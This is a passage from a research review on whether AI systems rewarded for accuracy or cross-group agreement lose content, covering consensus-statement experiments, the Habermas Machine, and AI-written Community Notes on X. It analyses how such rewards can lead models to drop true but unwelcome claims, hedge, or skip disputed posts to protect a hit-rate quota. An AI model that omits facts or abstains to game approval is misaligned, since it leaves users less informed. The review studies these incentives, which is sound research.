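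### From uncertain claims to disputed ones

Accuracy and agreement rewards both set a threshold for adding a claim. Under a precision reward, the claim must be more reliable than the average of those already in the answer. Under a reward based on the lower of two groups' approval, it must please the less satisfied group, or at least not displease either group enough to lower the minimum. In both cases, adding a claim that many readers would find useful can lower the reward.

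But the two rewards penalize different claims. Here are four that an answer about the invented city's minimum wage might include:

| | Both groups accept it | One group dislikes it |
|---|---|---|
| **Well supported** | The number of workers covered. Both rewards keep it. | Earnings rose by 9%. An accuracy reward keeps it, and an agreement-based reward may drop it. |
| **Doubtful** | The city's economy is the strongest in the region. An accuracy reward drops it, and an agreement-based reward may keep it. | The raise forced two restaurants to close. Both rewards tend to drop it. |

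In the accuracy experiments, models readily dropped claims that were risky to make, sometimes including true ones. Because these experiments rewarded accuracy rather than agreement, they can't show that an agreement-based reward would remove well-supported but unwelcome facts.

The remedies also differ. The models in these experiments were small and answered from memory, so many of their claims were uncertain. An accuracy reward gives a system less incentive to leave out the rise in earnings if the system can look up the payroll data. Under an agreement-based reward, better evidence helps only if it changes how people react. Members of group R may already believe that earnings rose and still dislike an answer that says so.

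The 0.95 calculation applies if a single objectionable claim makes a reader reject the whole answer, and the pressure toward short answers would then be strong. If readers instead weigh the good parts against the bad, as in the earlier arithmetic, length alone doesn't lower approval. Objections also cluster, and someone who rejects an answer over the earnings figure can't reject it again over another fact that favors the same side.

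The increase in irrelevant but true claims seems more likely to carry over to an agreement-based reward, since undisputed facts are as safe under that reward as facts about immigration law were under the accuracy reward. Rewarding the number of claims would probably add more irrelevant claims.

A checklist would do more, because it lists the facts that have to appear. Suppose that in the minimum-wage example, the developer adds up to w points, in proportion to how much of a three-item checklist the answer includes. The full answer then scores 60 + w and the answer that gives only the number of workers covered scores 66 + w/3, so the full answer wins if w is greater than 9. At w = 9, the checklist has the same effect as an omission penalty of 3 points per claim, but it doesn't rely on raters noticing what is missing.

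A checklist built with Li, Wang and colleagues' method would cover earnings and hours only if the model already mentioned them and Wikipedia supported them. If the developer instead let each group veto items, the two disputed findings could disappear from the checklist for the same reason they disappeared from the answer.

The prediction about refusals transfers least to agreement-based rewards. An accuracy reward may treat a refusal as free of error, but an agreement-based reward scores it by how the two groups would rate it. People on either side who asked what happened to wages may be annoyed to get no answer.

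## Human-rated experiments: systems built to write statements a divided group accepts

Several teams have built AI systems that write for divided groups, and people generally rated the results as good and preferred them to the alternatives. This counts against the idea that selecting for agreement quickly strips a text of content. But most of the experiments compared a finished system with human writers or older texts, so they rarely isolate the effect of selection on content.

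### Statements for groups of four or five

In 2022, Bakker and colleagues built a system using Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. They first trained it on drafts that earlier participants had rated highly for quality. The researchers had told those participants that a good statement should be clear and coherent and should justify its position. Before any selection for agreement began, the model had therefore already learned to give reasons. The main version of the system then generated 16 drafts and kept the one with the highest mean predicted agreement.

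The researchers compared these statements with single, unselected drafts from the same model. Selection raised agreement by 0.12 on a log-odds scale (standard error 0.047), so the odds of a higher rating rose by about 13%. The earlier training on high-quality drafts raised agreement more, by 0.40, or about 49% in odds, compared with prompting the original model with a few examples. On topics outside the training data, the two gains were closer, at 0.26 and 0.35.

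In about half of the discussions, at least one person began on the opposite side from the rest. Everyone at least mildly agreed with the selected statement in 40.8% of these discussions (95% confidence interval 35.4 to 46.2), compared with 31.9% (26.8 to 36.9) for unselected drafts. People also gave the selected statements higher ratings for quality. Removing the reasons from the statements should have lowered these ratings, unless people simply gave higher quality ratings to statements they agreed with. Bakker and colleagues raise that possibility and say they don't know exactly why people preferred the selected statements.

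Selection could have changed the text substantially even though agreement rose only slightly. Choosing the best of 16 drafts raises the predicted score by about 1.8 standard deviations. If the reward model's predictions depended heavily on vagueness and only weakly on what people wanted, the statements could have become much vaguer with little gain in actual agreement.

Bakker and colleagues also tested whether the system wrote generic statements that would suit anybody. In groups of five, they sometimes gave the model only three or four of the opinions, then asked all five people to rate the statement it wrote. People whose opinions the model had been given agreed with the statement more, by 0.47 points on the seven-point scale (0.21 to 0.73). Their quality ratings were only 0.10 points higher, which could easily be chance (−0.05 to 0.25). A purely generic statement would not produce the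 gap in agreement.

However, a statement can suit a particular group without being specific. "Taxes are too high" contains little detail, but the model would be more likely to write it if it hadn't seen the opinion of the one person who wanted higher taxes. The researchers also report the gap only for selected statements, so it can't show whether selection made the statements more or less generic.

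The choice of welfare function made no reliable difference overall. In the only comparison that clearly differed from chance, drafts selected for the highest predicted mean agreement had higher minimum agreement than drafts selected for the highest predicted minimum, the opposite of what would be expected. This may be because a wrong prediction about one person can determine the minimum but has less effect on the mean.

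### What became of three opinions on speed limits

Bakker and colleagues printed several example consensus statements, including one on the question "Should we lower the speed limit on roads?" They picked it at random from statements that combined three opinions on a divisive question. The statement describes current limits as appropriate and supports stricter enforcement, especially where there are many pedestrians, such as near schools. It also supports more public education about how driving too fast affects fuel efficiency and pollution. The table shows where each point appears in the three opinions.

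| Point | Participant | In the consensus statement |
|---|---|---|
| The higher limits need no change | 1 | Kept, and extended to all limits |
| Current limits are mainly fine | 3 | Kept, without "mainly" |
| The lower limits need better enforcement | 1 | Kept, with a focus on pedestrians and schools |
| Lower limits around schools and parks are good | 3 | Softened: schools appear only as places for enforcement |
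| Driving faster causes pollution and wastes fuel | 2 | Softened to a subject for public education |
| Speed limits should come down | 2 | Dropped |
| Some lower limits, such as 30 mph in built-up areas, should come down | 1 | Dropped |
| Accidents or deaths would fall | 1 and 2 | Dropped |
| Driving faster hardly shortens journeys | 2 | Dropped |
| Tire wear spreads rubber particles | 2 | Dropped |
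| Reducing the higher limits would have little effect | 1 | Dropped |

Two of the three people wanted at least some limits lowered, yet the statement endorses the current limits. It takes a side on the main question, so it isn't vague there, and its only hedges are "we believe" and "we feel". But it omits details from the three opinions, including the only figure in them.

Disagreement can't explain every omission. Two participants mentioned accidents or deaths, and the third would hardly have objected to preventing them. Some of the loss is due to compression, since the opinions total 123 words and the statement has 63. We can't tell whether selection caused any of the loss, because the paper doesn't include the other 15 drafts. A single example also can't show what the average statement is like.

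The statements in the paper's other examples also favor one side. The selected statement on banning smoking in the home supports a ban in public places but not in homes, because homes are private. Two participants strongly agreed with it, one somewhat agreed and one somewhat disagreed. An unselected draft would ban smoking at home only when children were present. One participant agreed with that draft, two were neutral and one disagreed. On the seven-point scale, the selected statement had the higher mean (5.5 against 4.0) and the higher minimum (3 against 2). But the selected statement did not mention children, although two of the four participants had mentioned protecting them.

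The statement selected on whether the government should subsidize house prices mostly copies one participant's opinion, including a remark about not wanting to give a "handout to the idle". It ignores the objection of another participant, who opposed subsidies outright. The statement fails to find common ground, but not because it is vague. Selecting statements by the mean risks this kind of failure.

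### The Habermas Machine

A later system from much the same team is named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who argued that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues ran experiments with 5,734 people in the UK, reported in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, 2024). Participants in groups of about five wrote opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafted 16 statements, and a reward model predicted how each person would rank them.

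The system then combined the predicted rankings in a simulated election using the Schulze method, which compares drafts in pairs and picks the draft that would beat every other by majority vote, if there is one. If majorities form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the method compares the strengths of the chains of victories that connect the drafts.

Under this rule, everyone has an equal vote, without a veto. If three people would approve of draft A at 0.9 and two at 0.2, while all five would approve of draft B at 0.6, A wins by three votes to two, even though its lowest approval is 0.2 and B's is 0.6. The Habermas Machine therefore doesn't use an agreement-based reward in the strict sense, and a bland draft has less of an advantage than it would if the rule chose the draft with the highest minimum approval.

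The participants ranked several winners of these simulated elections and wrote criticisms of the top-ranked one. The system used the criticisms to draft new statements, and the group voted again.

#### Comparison with human mediators

In 75 groups, an extra member acted as mediator and wrote a competing statement. Participants preferred the machine's statements 56% of the time. A separate group of 155 raters judged the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the mediators'. Their ratings showed no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarized the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

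This is some of the best evidence that statements selected for group approval needn't be empty, but it has two weaknesses. The machine's statements were about 20% longer on average (126 words against 105), which may explain some of their advantage in informativeness, though participants still endorsed them more after a correction for length. The human mediators also earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement, so they too were writing for approval. The comparison therefore shows that the machine was better than amateurs at writing for approval, but not what either would have written without that aim.

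#### Criticism from the minority

Participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. To check whether they just preferred the later statement, the researchers also had the system write some revisions without access to the criticisms. Groups ranked these below the revisions that used the criticisms.

This step could preserve content that selection alone would remove. In the minimum-wage example, a participant could ask for the missing figure on restaurant hours, and the next drafts might include it. But another participant could ask the system to remove the finding on earnings. Tessler and colleagues measured how far the criticisms moved a statement toward the minority's position, but not how many facts they added or removed.

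The researchers used a program that represents a text as a list of 768 numbers to place each opinion and statement on a line from clear disagreement with a proposal to clear agreement. They then estimated how much weight each side's opinions had in the group statement. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the original statements and 0.36 in the versions revised after the criticisms, so the statements didn't gain approval by leaving out minority opinions.

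A statement's position on this line, however, is a poor measure of how vague it is. "People disagree about taxes" and "We should raise income tax and cut fuel duty" might both fall near the middle, but only the second contains a proposal.

The effect on participants suggests the statements had some content. After using the system, groups were about eight percentage points closer to agreement on the issues, while groups that only read one another's opinions didn't change. In two thirds of the discussions, participants said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original text did. People may also move toward a group's position just because they have learned what it is. But Dong and colleagues found that participants agreed less strongly with the Habermas Machine's more ambiguous statements, which also suggests that vagueness wasn't the source of the system's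 appeal.

#### Objections

Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, object that the election only chooses among drafts written by a language model. The model therefore controls which ideas can win. If all 16 drafts omit a fact, no voting rule can add it. The round of criticism partly addresses this objection, because participants who notice that something is missing can ask for it.

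The Habermas Machine also doesn't check facts. It works from what participants write, so it may repeat their mistakes, and nothing prompts it to include evidence that none of them mentioned. Its results on questions such as the voting age are therefore weak evidence of whether an AI rewarded for agreement would keep an unwelcome statistic in its answers.

Results from groups of five may not hold for larger groups, especially if the least satisfied person decides the outcome. Suppose each claim annoys 5% of people, independently of one another. The chance that nobody objects to a given claim is 77% in a group of five but only 0.6% in a group of 100. Under majority voting, the same claim could still win easily. A larger version of the system might therefore write different statements depending on how it counted votes.

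### Fact-checking notes chosen by a simulated jury

By late 2024, 91% of posts with a proposed note on Community Notes had no note that qualified for display. In *Supernotes*, De, Baxter and colleagues (2024) tried to get a note displayed on some of these posts by combining several notes that had not qualified into a new one.

For each post, the language model GPT-4o-mini wrote 100 candidate notes from the existing notes. A neural network trained on 2.1 million past ratings then predicted how each member of a randomly chosen jury of raters would react to each candidate. The Community Notes formula turned these predictions into a bridging score, so this system is the closest one here to an agreement-based reward. The system kept the highest-scoring candidate that did not use biased language, speculate, introduce new links or exceed 280 characters excluding links.

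In one example, a post claimed that President Biden would cancel medical debt if reelected. One existing note said he lacked the authority, citing a Supreme Court ruling on student loans. Another said he was "not going to do it", and a third mentioned his administration's plan to keep medical debt off credit reports. The new note combines the point about authority with the credit report plan and drops the prediction about what Biden would do. It also specifies that he can't cancel the debt "unilaterally", which makes the claim weaker but more accurate. The new note is less partisan than some of the originals and still has two checkable facts with sources.

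De and colleagues tested the system on 100 posts with 42 Americans, divided equally between left and right. Participants preferred the new notes to the best existing ones 75.2% of the time. They also rated the new notes higher for sources, clarity, tone, coverage of key points and context. The average bridging score, calculated from the participants' ratings, was 0.32 for the new notes and 0.24 for the existing ones.

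The better coverage could come entirely from combining notes, since a text based on several notes can contain facts that no single note had. To find out what the jury contributed, the researchers asked 20 people to compare its choice with a random candidate. These raters preferred the jury's choice 61.5% of the time (57 to 66), and 59.1% of the time (50 to 68) when both candidates drew on the same existing notes. But the researchers asked only which candidate was more helpful, so we don't know whether the jury's choices contained more facts or fewer.

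The jury's predictions also seem to have been too high. The experiment included only posts where the new note had a predicted score above 0.40, the threshold for display, but the average score from real people was 0.32. Picking the highest of 100 imperfect predictions would produce such a gap, because the highest prediction is usually partly due to luck. Paid survey participants may also have given lower ratings than Community Notes users would. Neither explanation implies overoptimization, which the researchers couldn't have detected because they didn't vary the number of candidates.

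### Choosing each word for the least satisfied person

Blair and Larson's own system tries to satisfy everyone while it writes, instead of choosing among finished drafts. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each participant, the researchers prompted a model with that person's opinion and treated the probability it gave to each token as a measure of the person's approval. Let πᵢ(aₜ) be the probability that participant i's model gives to token t. In the experiments, the score of a statement with L tokens was

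maxᵢ exp( −(1/L) × Σₜ ln πᵢ(aₜ) )

This score is the highest perplexity that any participant's model assigns to the statement. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is, and a lower score is better. No people rated these statements.

Blair and Larson warn that greedy search, which chooses the best token one at a time, could lead to hedging. In an invented example, a statement for two participants, L and R, starts "The government should". L's model gives "raise" a probability of 0.6 as the next word, but R's gives it 0.05 because R expects a tax increase to follow. Both give "consider" 0.2. If greedy search favors the least satisfied participant by comparing each word's lowest probability, it picks "consider", because 0.2 is higher than 0.05.

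Looking further ahead can change the choice. Suppose that after "raise", the phrase "the tax-free allowance" has a probability of 0.3 for L and 0.9 for R. Multiplying the probabilities gives the whole phrase 0.18 for L and 0.045 for R. If "consider" leads only to "all the options", with a probability of 0.2 for both, that phrase gets 0.04 for each. The specific proposal now wins, since its lower score, 0.045, is higher than 0.04. On this account, some hedging occurs because the search doesn't look far enough ahead to find a compromise that exists. But the researchers' comparisons didn't include greedy search, so the idea is untested.

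Their experiments included beam search, which keeps several partial statements at each step. With four partial statements, it reached an average perplexity of 2.87 on three questions from the Habermas Machine's data, compared with 6.35 for choosing the best of four complete drafts. But the score measures how predictable a statement is as well as whether a person would agree with it. For example, a 20-token statement with an average log-probability of −1.5 has a perplexity of 4.5. Adding ten tokens of stock phrases at −0.3 each lowers the perplexity to 3.0 without proposing anything new. Likelihood correlated positively with agreement in 42 people's ratings of statements about abortion, but Blair and Larson describe the correlation as "somewhat low".

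The statements they printed for Bowling Green, Kentucky, and the surrounding county illustrate the danger. Three methods combined 41 people's views on how to improve the area:

| Method | Perplexity | Traffic | Housing | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine with a prompted model | 14.08 | Install traffic cameras | Protect renters' rights | Support refugees and immigrants |
| Best of four drafts | 6.17 | Improve flow and safety | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
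| Beam search | 3.29 | Upgrade roads and traffic management | Address the lack of affordable housing | Welcome all residents, whatever their background |

The statement with the worst score has the most concrete proposals. The one with the best score replaces support for refugees and immigrants with a welcome for everybody, which hardly anyone could oppose. But the beam search statement doesn't fit the pattern, since it is more detailed than the best of four drafts. The pattern also comes from a single run, and the methods differ in more than how hard they optimize.

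More search didn't always help. In a separate test on five questions, widening the beam from four partial statements to eight raised the average perplexity from 7.8 to 12.6, probably because the search discarded promising statements too early. Overoptimization doesn't explain the result, since the score itself got worse.

One comparison looks more like overoptimization. A method that searched three tokens ahead had a better average perplexity than the best of ten drafts, 8.0 compared with 9.0. But it did worse when GPT-4.1 ranked the statements from six methods on behalf of each participant, with an average worst rank of 5.8, compared with 4.3 for the best of ten. This is weak evidence because it covers only five questions with three runs each, and the judge was another language model.

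### How hard each system selected

The four teams varied the strength of selection in different ways. The KL figures below are upper limits from the best-of-n formula.

| Study | Drafts | KL limit (nats) | Selection compared | Ratings related to content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakker and colleagues | 16 | 1.8 | One draft or the best of 16 | Quality |
| Tessler and colleagues | 16 | 1.8, before people vote | With or without the reward model | Clarity and informativeness, against human mediators |
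| De and colleagues | 100 | 3.6 | A random or a selected candidate | Coverage and context, against existing notes |
| Blair and Larson | Up to 50 | 2.9 | One to 50 drafts, and different beam widths | None from people |

None of these teams appears to have measured how hedging, specificity or the number of claims changed as selection got stronger. The quality ratings that Bakker and colleagues collected are the closest measure, but they cover only two levels of selection.

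The table leaves out the KL divergence for beam search because the figure would be misleading. If a search always produced the same 50-token statement, and the original model gave each token a probability of one half, the divergence would be 50 × ln 2, or about 35 nats. Much of that would reflect the loss of randomness, since even a search that ignored people's approval would give a similar result.

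Raters could easily have missed a loss of content at these levels of selection. In the statistical model used earlier, the expected change in the number of claims is r × σ × M_n, and M_n is about 2.5 for 100 candidates. Fact-checking notes are short, so σ, the standard deviation of the number of claims, might be only 1. With the same guessed correlation of −0.2 between claims and reward, selection would remove about half a claim per note. Somebody comparing two notes would probably not notice this, but a researcher could detect it by counting claims in a few hundred selected and unselected notes.

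## Deployed systems: AI-written Community Notes on X

AI systems on X already write for readers who disagree with each other, on a far larger scale than in any of these experiments. The largest, the Community Writer, wrote 41% of all notes proposed in June 2026 and 52% of those that won enough approval for X to display them, according to Miller and colleagues, who built it at SpaceXAI. The notes that AI writers publish don't look emptier than human ones. But the Community Writer publishes nothing on most of the posts it processes, and nobody seems to have measured how training on human approval changed the notes it does publish.

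### From a post to a published note

X opened Community Notes to AI writers in September 2025. Outsiders can run one, and human contributors rate its notes under the same bridging formula as everyone else's. The Community Writer follows the same rules as the outside systems. It takes posts from feeds that X compiles from users' requests for notes and similar signals, and handles each post in six steps:

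1. A filter called the Notable Post Model predicts whether the post will get a note that raters find helpful, using the post's text, its author's history and other users' reactions. The system drops posts with low scores.
2. Two language models research the remaining posts on the web and on X, and either draft a note or decline. One is Grok 4.20, a general-purpose model with a detailed prompt. The other is CN Grok, which needs only a short prompt because SpaceXAI trained it further on Community Notes data.
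3. Each model writes up to three drafts, and a model called ClaimOpinion picks the best from each set.
4. Other models reject weak drafts. One predicts whether raters would find the note helpful. Another compares the draft with 100 recent notes that succeeded and 100 that failed. A third checks whether the sources match any images or video in the post.
5. If both language models have a draft left, the system submits the one from CN Grok.
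6. After publication, a Deletion Model checks the ratings every minute and withdraws notes that are unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three ratings.

ClaimOpinion might prevent some loss of content. It is a small language model trained on past ratings to predict a note's final status and the tags raters attach to it. Its score estimates whether people will find a note helpful, based on whether the note addresses the post's claims and avoids opinion, so a note that ignores those claims should score badly.

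But a note can address a claim without telling readers much. Suppose a post says that the invented city's minimum-wage raise did nothing for low-paid workers' earnings. One note says those earnings rose by 9% after the raise, and another says official figures show that they changed. Both notes address the claim without giving an opinion, but only the first says whether earnings rose or fell, and by how much. Miller and colleagues don't report whether ClaimOpinion scores such notes differently.

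The system checks content more explicitly when it revises a note that hasn't yet succeeded. A model compares the two versions and is prompted to favor additions that introduce new claims or better sources, and cuts that make the note more concise, focused or correct. In June, only 3.8% of the posts with a revised draft ended with a published revision.

### Selection by filters

Choosing the best of three drafts shifts the output distribution by a KL divergence of at most 0.43 nats, but the filters can shift it further. If a filter passes a share a of drafts, each surviving draft becomes at most 1/a times as likely as before, so the KL divergence is at most ln(1/a). On the largest feed, the system submitted a note for 11.7% of the posts that had a draft. That gives a limit of about 2.1 nats, slightly more than the 1.8-nat limit for choosing the best of 16 drafts.

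Much of this selection affects which posts get notes rather than how the notes are worded. For example, if a filter rejects every correction of a joke, the remaining notes cover different posts but may be just as detailed. The overall rejection rate doesn't distinguish between these two effects.

### Longer notes with more sources

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of AI and human notes. From November 2025 to January 2026, Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer on X, separate from the Community Writer. It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and human contributors wrote 1,332 notes on about half of those posts. The analysis covers 108,169 ratings.

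In Li and Bakker's system, one language model searched for evidence, and another decided whether a note was necessary and, if so, wrote it. They didn't train either model on ratings. Predicted approval still affected the notes, because the prompt asked for notes that people with different viewpoints would find helpful, and ClaimOpinion filtered the results.

The AI notes averaged 35.8 words, compared with 26.9 for human notes, and 1.51 links compared with 1.23. Raters can also attach tags to explain their ratings. These are the average shares of ratings with each tag, for AI and human notes on the same posts:

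| Rating | Tag | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful or somewhat helpful | Addresses the claim | 69.0% | 68.3% |
| Helpful or somewhat helpful | Important context | 66.3% | 65.4% |
| Helpful or somewhat helpful | Good sources | 58.2% | 51.2% |
| Not or somewhat helpful | Missing key points | 38.4% | 39.0% |
| Not or somewhat helpful | Note not needed | 36.6% | 25.7% |
| Not or somewhat helpful | Opinion or speculation | 22.4% | 26.7% |
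| Not or somewhat helpful | Argumentative or biased | 15.4% | 22.3% |

The differences for addressing the claim, important context and missing key points are small and could easily be due to chance, but the other four differences are too large for that.

Raters used the "missing key points" tag equally often in critical ratings of AI and human notes, and AI notes received fewer critical ratings. On average, left-leaning raters judged an AI note unhelpful in 18% of their ratings, compared with 29% for a human note. For right-leaning raters, the figures were 24% and 29%. The tag therefore gives no sign that AI notes left out more of what raters wanted to know, though it captures only the omissions that raters notice.

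The extra length is weaker evidence, because a longer note can make fewer claims per word. If a typical AI note and a typical human note each made three claims, the AI note would have 8.4 claims per 100 words and the human note 11.2. The AI note's nine extra words might add another date, or only a phrase such as "according to multiple news reports".

Li and Bakker also found that longer notes got neither better nor worse ratings once they accounted for who wrote the note and for features such as its links and tone. This suggests that raters weren't pushing writers toward brevity, at least over the range of lengths that people and this AI system produce. Raters could still prefer vague notes to specific ones of the same length.

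The AI notes also did at least as well on the bridging score. X displayed a smaller share of the AI notes (13.1%) than of the human notes (18.0%), but the AI notes usually appeared later and so collected fewer ratings, which lowers a note's score. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, AI notes averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18. Longer notes with more sources could therefore win broad approval.

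But human contributors write for approval too, like the mediators who competed with the Habermas Machine. If the formula makes everyone's notes vaguer, AI and human notes could still look equally detailed.

#### Other AI writers

*AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), a report for the R Street Institute, a think tank, found a similar pattern across every AI writer on X. Purnell compared 31,464 AI notes with 392,451 human ones written between September 2025 and March 2026. The median AI note had 363 characters and the median human note 245, although these counts probably include the text of links, which were more common in AI notes. The tag for missing key points appeared in 46.3% of "not helpful" ratings for AI notes and 49.3% of those for human notes.

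Purnell also found that AI notes disputing a factual claim cited US statistical agencies more often than human notes did. Writers that avoided figures would be unlikely to do this. But AI and human writers choose different posts, and Purnell didn't restrict the comparison to posts with both kinds of note, so AI writers may cite these agencies more because they write about the economy more.

#### Notes revised after feedback

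Since February 2026, X has also had Grok draft "collaborative notes" and revise them in response to contributors' ratings and written suggestions. De and colleagues analyzed all 19,146 versions of these notes up to early May. Grok was most likely to adopt suggestions that corrected facts or added context, and it rarely adopted subjective judgments about policy. Notes generally became more helpful as revisions continued, and they improved most after suggestions that challenged the draft's main claim.

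This seems inconsistent with the idea that bridging scores rise mainly when a note contains less information. But when someone challenges a note's main claim, the revised claim could be either better supported or weaker, and De and colleagues didn't count claims in successive versions. Their analysis of which suggestions helped covers only 285 revisions. Collaborative notes also reached helpful status less often than ordinary AI or human notes, largely because few people rated them.

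### Publishing nothing

An AI writer can also avoid disapproval by not writing a note. Readers then learn nothing from it about the post, but no measure of the published notes would show the loss.

X's rules for AI writers encourage this. Each writer's daily quota depends on its hit rate:

hit rate = (helpful − not helpful) / (helpful + not helpful + undecided)

A writer with a hit rate of 10% can submit 50 notes a day. At 15%, the quota is 200, and at 20% it reaches the maximum of 500. X calculates the rate over the previous two weeks and leaves out undecided notes with fewer than 10 ratings, so writers don't lose quota for notes that few people saw.

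Divisive notes can lower the hit rate even if most raters like them. Purnell describes a filter in the scoring system that blocks a note when its support comes mostly from one side. A blocked note stays undecided even with dozens of ratings, but it still counts in the hit rate's denominator because it has more than 10.

The incentive to avoid disputed posts can be strong. Suppose an AI writer has a hit rate of 20% on uncontroversial posts and 8% on disputed ones. If it writes only on uncontroversial posts, it can submit 500 notes a day, and its helpful notes will outnumber its unhelpful ones by 100. If half of its notes are on disputed posts, its hit rate falls to 14%, its quota to 170, and that margin to about 24.

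The incentive is weaker when uncontroversial posts are scarce. If only 100 such posts a day needed a note, the same writer could add about 84 notes on disputed posts before reaching its quota. If it avoided disputed posts altogether, it would leave most of its quota unused.

The Community Writer is much more selective on large feeds, where fewer users have asked for a note on each post. This table shows how posts moved through the system in June 2026. Percentages for drafts exclude posts on which the Community Writer had already proposed a note, and each later percentage is a share of the previous step.

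| Feed | Posts | Passed the first filter | Draft written | Note submitted | Note shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 11,995 | 100.0% | 80.6% | 28.4% | 10.5% |
| Large | 64,627 | 86.4% | 80.5% | 29.8% | 7.9% |
| XL | 181,702 | 54.4% | 72.1% | 20.2% | 9.6% |
| XXL | 682,889 | 17.1% | 65.9% | 11.7% | 10.5% |

Miller and colleagues report that 8,981 posts on the XXL feed, or 1.3% of the total, had a submitted note. The success rate hardly differs between the smallest and largest feeds because the system applies stricter thresholds on the larger ones. Posts can move to a smaller feed as more users ask for a note, so a rejection on the XXL feed isn't always final.

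Most of this selectivity looks sensible. The first filter removed 83% of the posts on the XXL feed, but only about a quarter of those that had a helpful human note. Miller and colleagues report that the feed contained 73.4% of all posts with such a note before filtering and 55.8% afterwards.

However, this test measures only how many broadly acceptable notes the filter loses, so it can't detect the loss of notes that divide people. If an accurate note on immigration would please one side and anger the other, the post will probably never get a note rated helpful, whoever writes it. The test then counts dropping the post as a correct prediction.

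The Deletion Model could also remove divisive notes. It receives separate counts of ratings from contributors on each side and in the middle, so it can learn that an early split predicts failure. It might delete a note after a few ratings even if later raters would have supported it. Miller and colleagues don't report how often this happens or on which subjects.

### Whether AI writers skip disputed subjects

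Many posts are better left without a note because they are jokes, statements of taste, or claims that nobody can yet check. AI notes were tagged "not needed" more often than human ones, and Li and Bakker found that their system's notes often got this tag when it had taken satire or an opinion literally. Writing fewer of those notes would be an improvement. The worry is that a misleading post that can be checked will get no note because the correction would annoy one side.

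A filter trained on past outcomes could learn to avoid such posts. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) compares notes on controversial content with other notes after X introduced Rating Impact, a score that contributors earn when their ratings match a note's eventual status. Notes on controversial content were less likely to reach Helpful status. The paper defines controversy in two ways, by topic and by the size of the note's viewpoint factor. The second definition is partly circular, because the scoring formula credits a note only with approval that it hasn't already attributed to viewpoint.

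Purnell's figures fit this pattern for human writers, since X displayed 5.7% of their notes on politics and 8.9% of their notes overall. For AI writers, the shares were 15.8% and 18.0%. The Notable Post Model uses the text of a post, among other inputs, to identify posts likely to have a helpful note, so it could give political posts lower scores without being programmed to.

Whether it does is unclear. Miller and colleagues report what share of helpful notes AI and human writers each wrote in 10 subject areas, but they don't break down the filters' decisions by subject. They say human notes often do well on subjects that change quickly or require nuanced awareness. That could equally describe a divisive political claim or breaking news about an earthquake.

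Li and Bakker provide better data on their own AI writer. Politics and elections was the most common subject among the posts it wrote notes on, and also in a sample of posts that only human contributors had written notes on. The subject made up between 21% and 25% of the posts in every group, so this AI writer didn't avoid politics more than people did. Its notes on politics also got better ratings than human notes on the same subject.

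Human note writers may avoid disputed subjects too, which would make them a poor standard of comparison. De and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Wack, Warren and Alam, which found that Community Notes in general tend to appear on subjects that are easier to check.

Li and Bakker also looked at what happened to the posts their system skipped. It classified 29.0% of the posts it retrieved as needing no note and another 6.9% as having too little evidence. This is what other writers did with those posts:

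| Reason for skipping | Any human note | Helpful human note | Helpful note by another AI writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No note needed | 38.6% | 7.8% | 2.0% |
| Too little evidence | 45.1% | 12.2% | 2.2% |

For at least 7.8% of the posts in the first row, the system was wrong by the raters' standard, because people on both sides rated a note helpful. On another 31%, human contributors wrote notes, but none reached helpful status. Some of those notes were probably unnecessary or wrong. Others may have been accurate but divisive, and those are the losses that matter here, but we can't tell from these outcomes which notes were which.

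Among the posts the system skipped for lack of evidence, human contributors wrote notes on 94% of those about sports and 73% of those about AI-generated content, but on only 33% of those about politics. The system seems to have struggled most where it lacked tools or sources, such as a way to detect AI-generated images, and avoiding notes that might offend one side wouldn't produce that pattern.

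The model's instructions also explain why it wrote no note on some posts. The prompt told it to skip posts that were mostly opinion, to answer "not enough evidence" when the evidence was weak or mixed, and to choose "no note needed" when unsure. A post claiming that the minimum-wage raise had hurt low-paid workers could easily meet one of these conditions, since earnings rose while restaurants cut hours. A note could state both findings, but the model would write nothing, even without any reward for approval.

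X's interface also limits AI writers to posts they classify as misleading, so they can't add a missing figure to an accurate but one-sided post without classifying it as misleading. Purnell found that 17.6% of human notes were on posts that the note writers hadn't marked as misleading.

As fewer systems write more of the notes, each system's omissions matter more. According to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of the visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, and their subjects and languages reflected how their operators had set them up. Li and colleagues had expected human contributors to write on subjects that AI writers overlook, and to some extent they do. In June, 30% of the posts with a helpful note had no proposed note from any AI system. But people are less likely to fill the gap if the formula would reject the missing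 notes no matter who wrote them.

### Two models on the same posts

One feature of the Community Writer comes close to testing whether training for approval reduces content. When both of its language models have an acceptable draft, the system normally submits only CN Grok's. On a random 10% of posts, Miller and colleagues let it submit Grok 4.20's note too. This should have produced pairs of notes on the same posts, one from a model specially trained on Community Notes data and the other from a general-purpose model.

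There were at most about 3,900 such pairs in June, since the system submitted at least one new note on roughly 38,700 posts. The number must be lower, because both models had to produce a draft that passed every filter. Even several hundred pairs would be useful for counting claims, figures and hedges, but Miller and colleagues report no comparison of the two models' notes.

Such a comparison would be hard to interpret because the models have different prompts. Grok 4.20's detailed prompt asks for notes that are convincing, concise, objective and well sourced, so the prompt might be the reason if its notes contained more claims. Miller and colleagues also describe CN Grok only as a custom Grok model, so Grok 4.20 may not be the model that SpaceXAI started from.

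The filters would hide part of any difference between CN Grok's notes and Grok 4.20's. Suppose CN Grok usually wrote two claims per note and Grok 4.20 usually wrote four, and the filters rejected most notes with more than two. The published notes would look much alike, because few of Grok 4.20's more detailed drafts would pass. To see what training changed, a researcher would need all the drafts, including those that ClaimOpinion and the other filters rejected.

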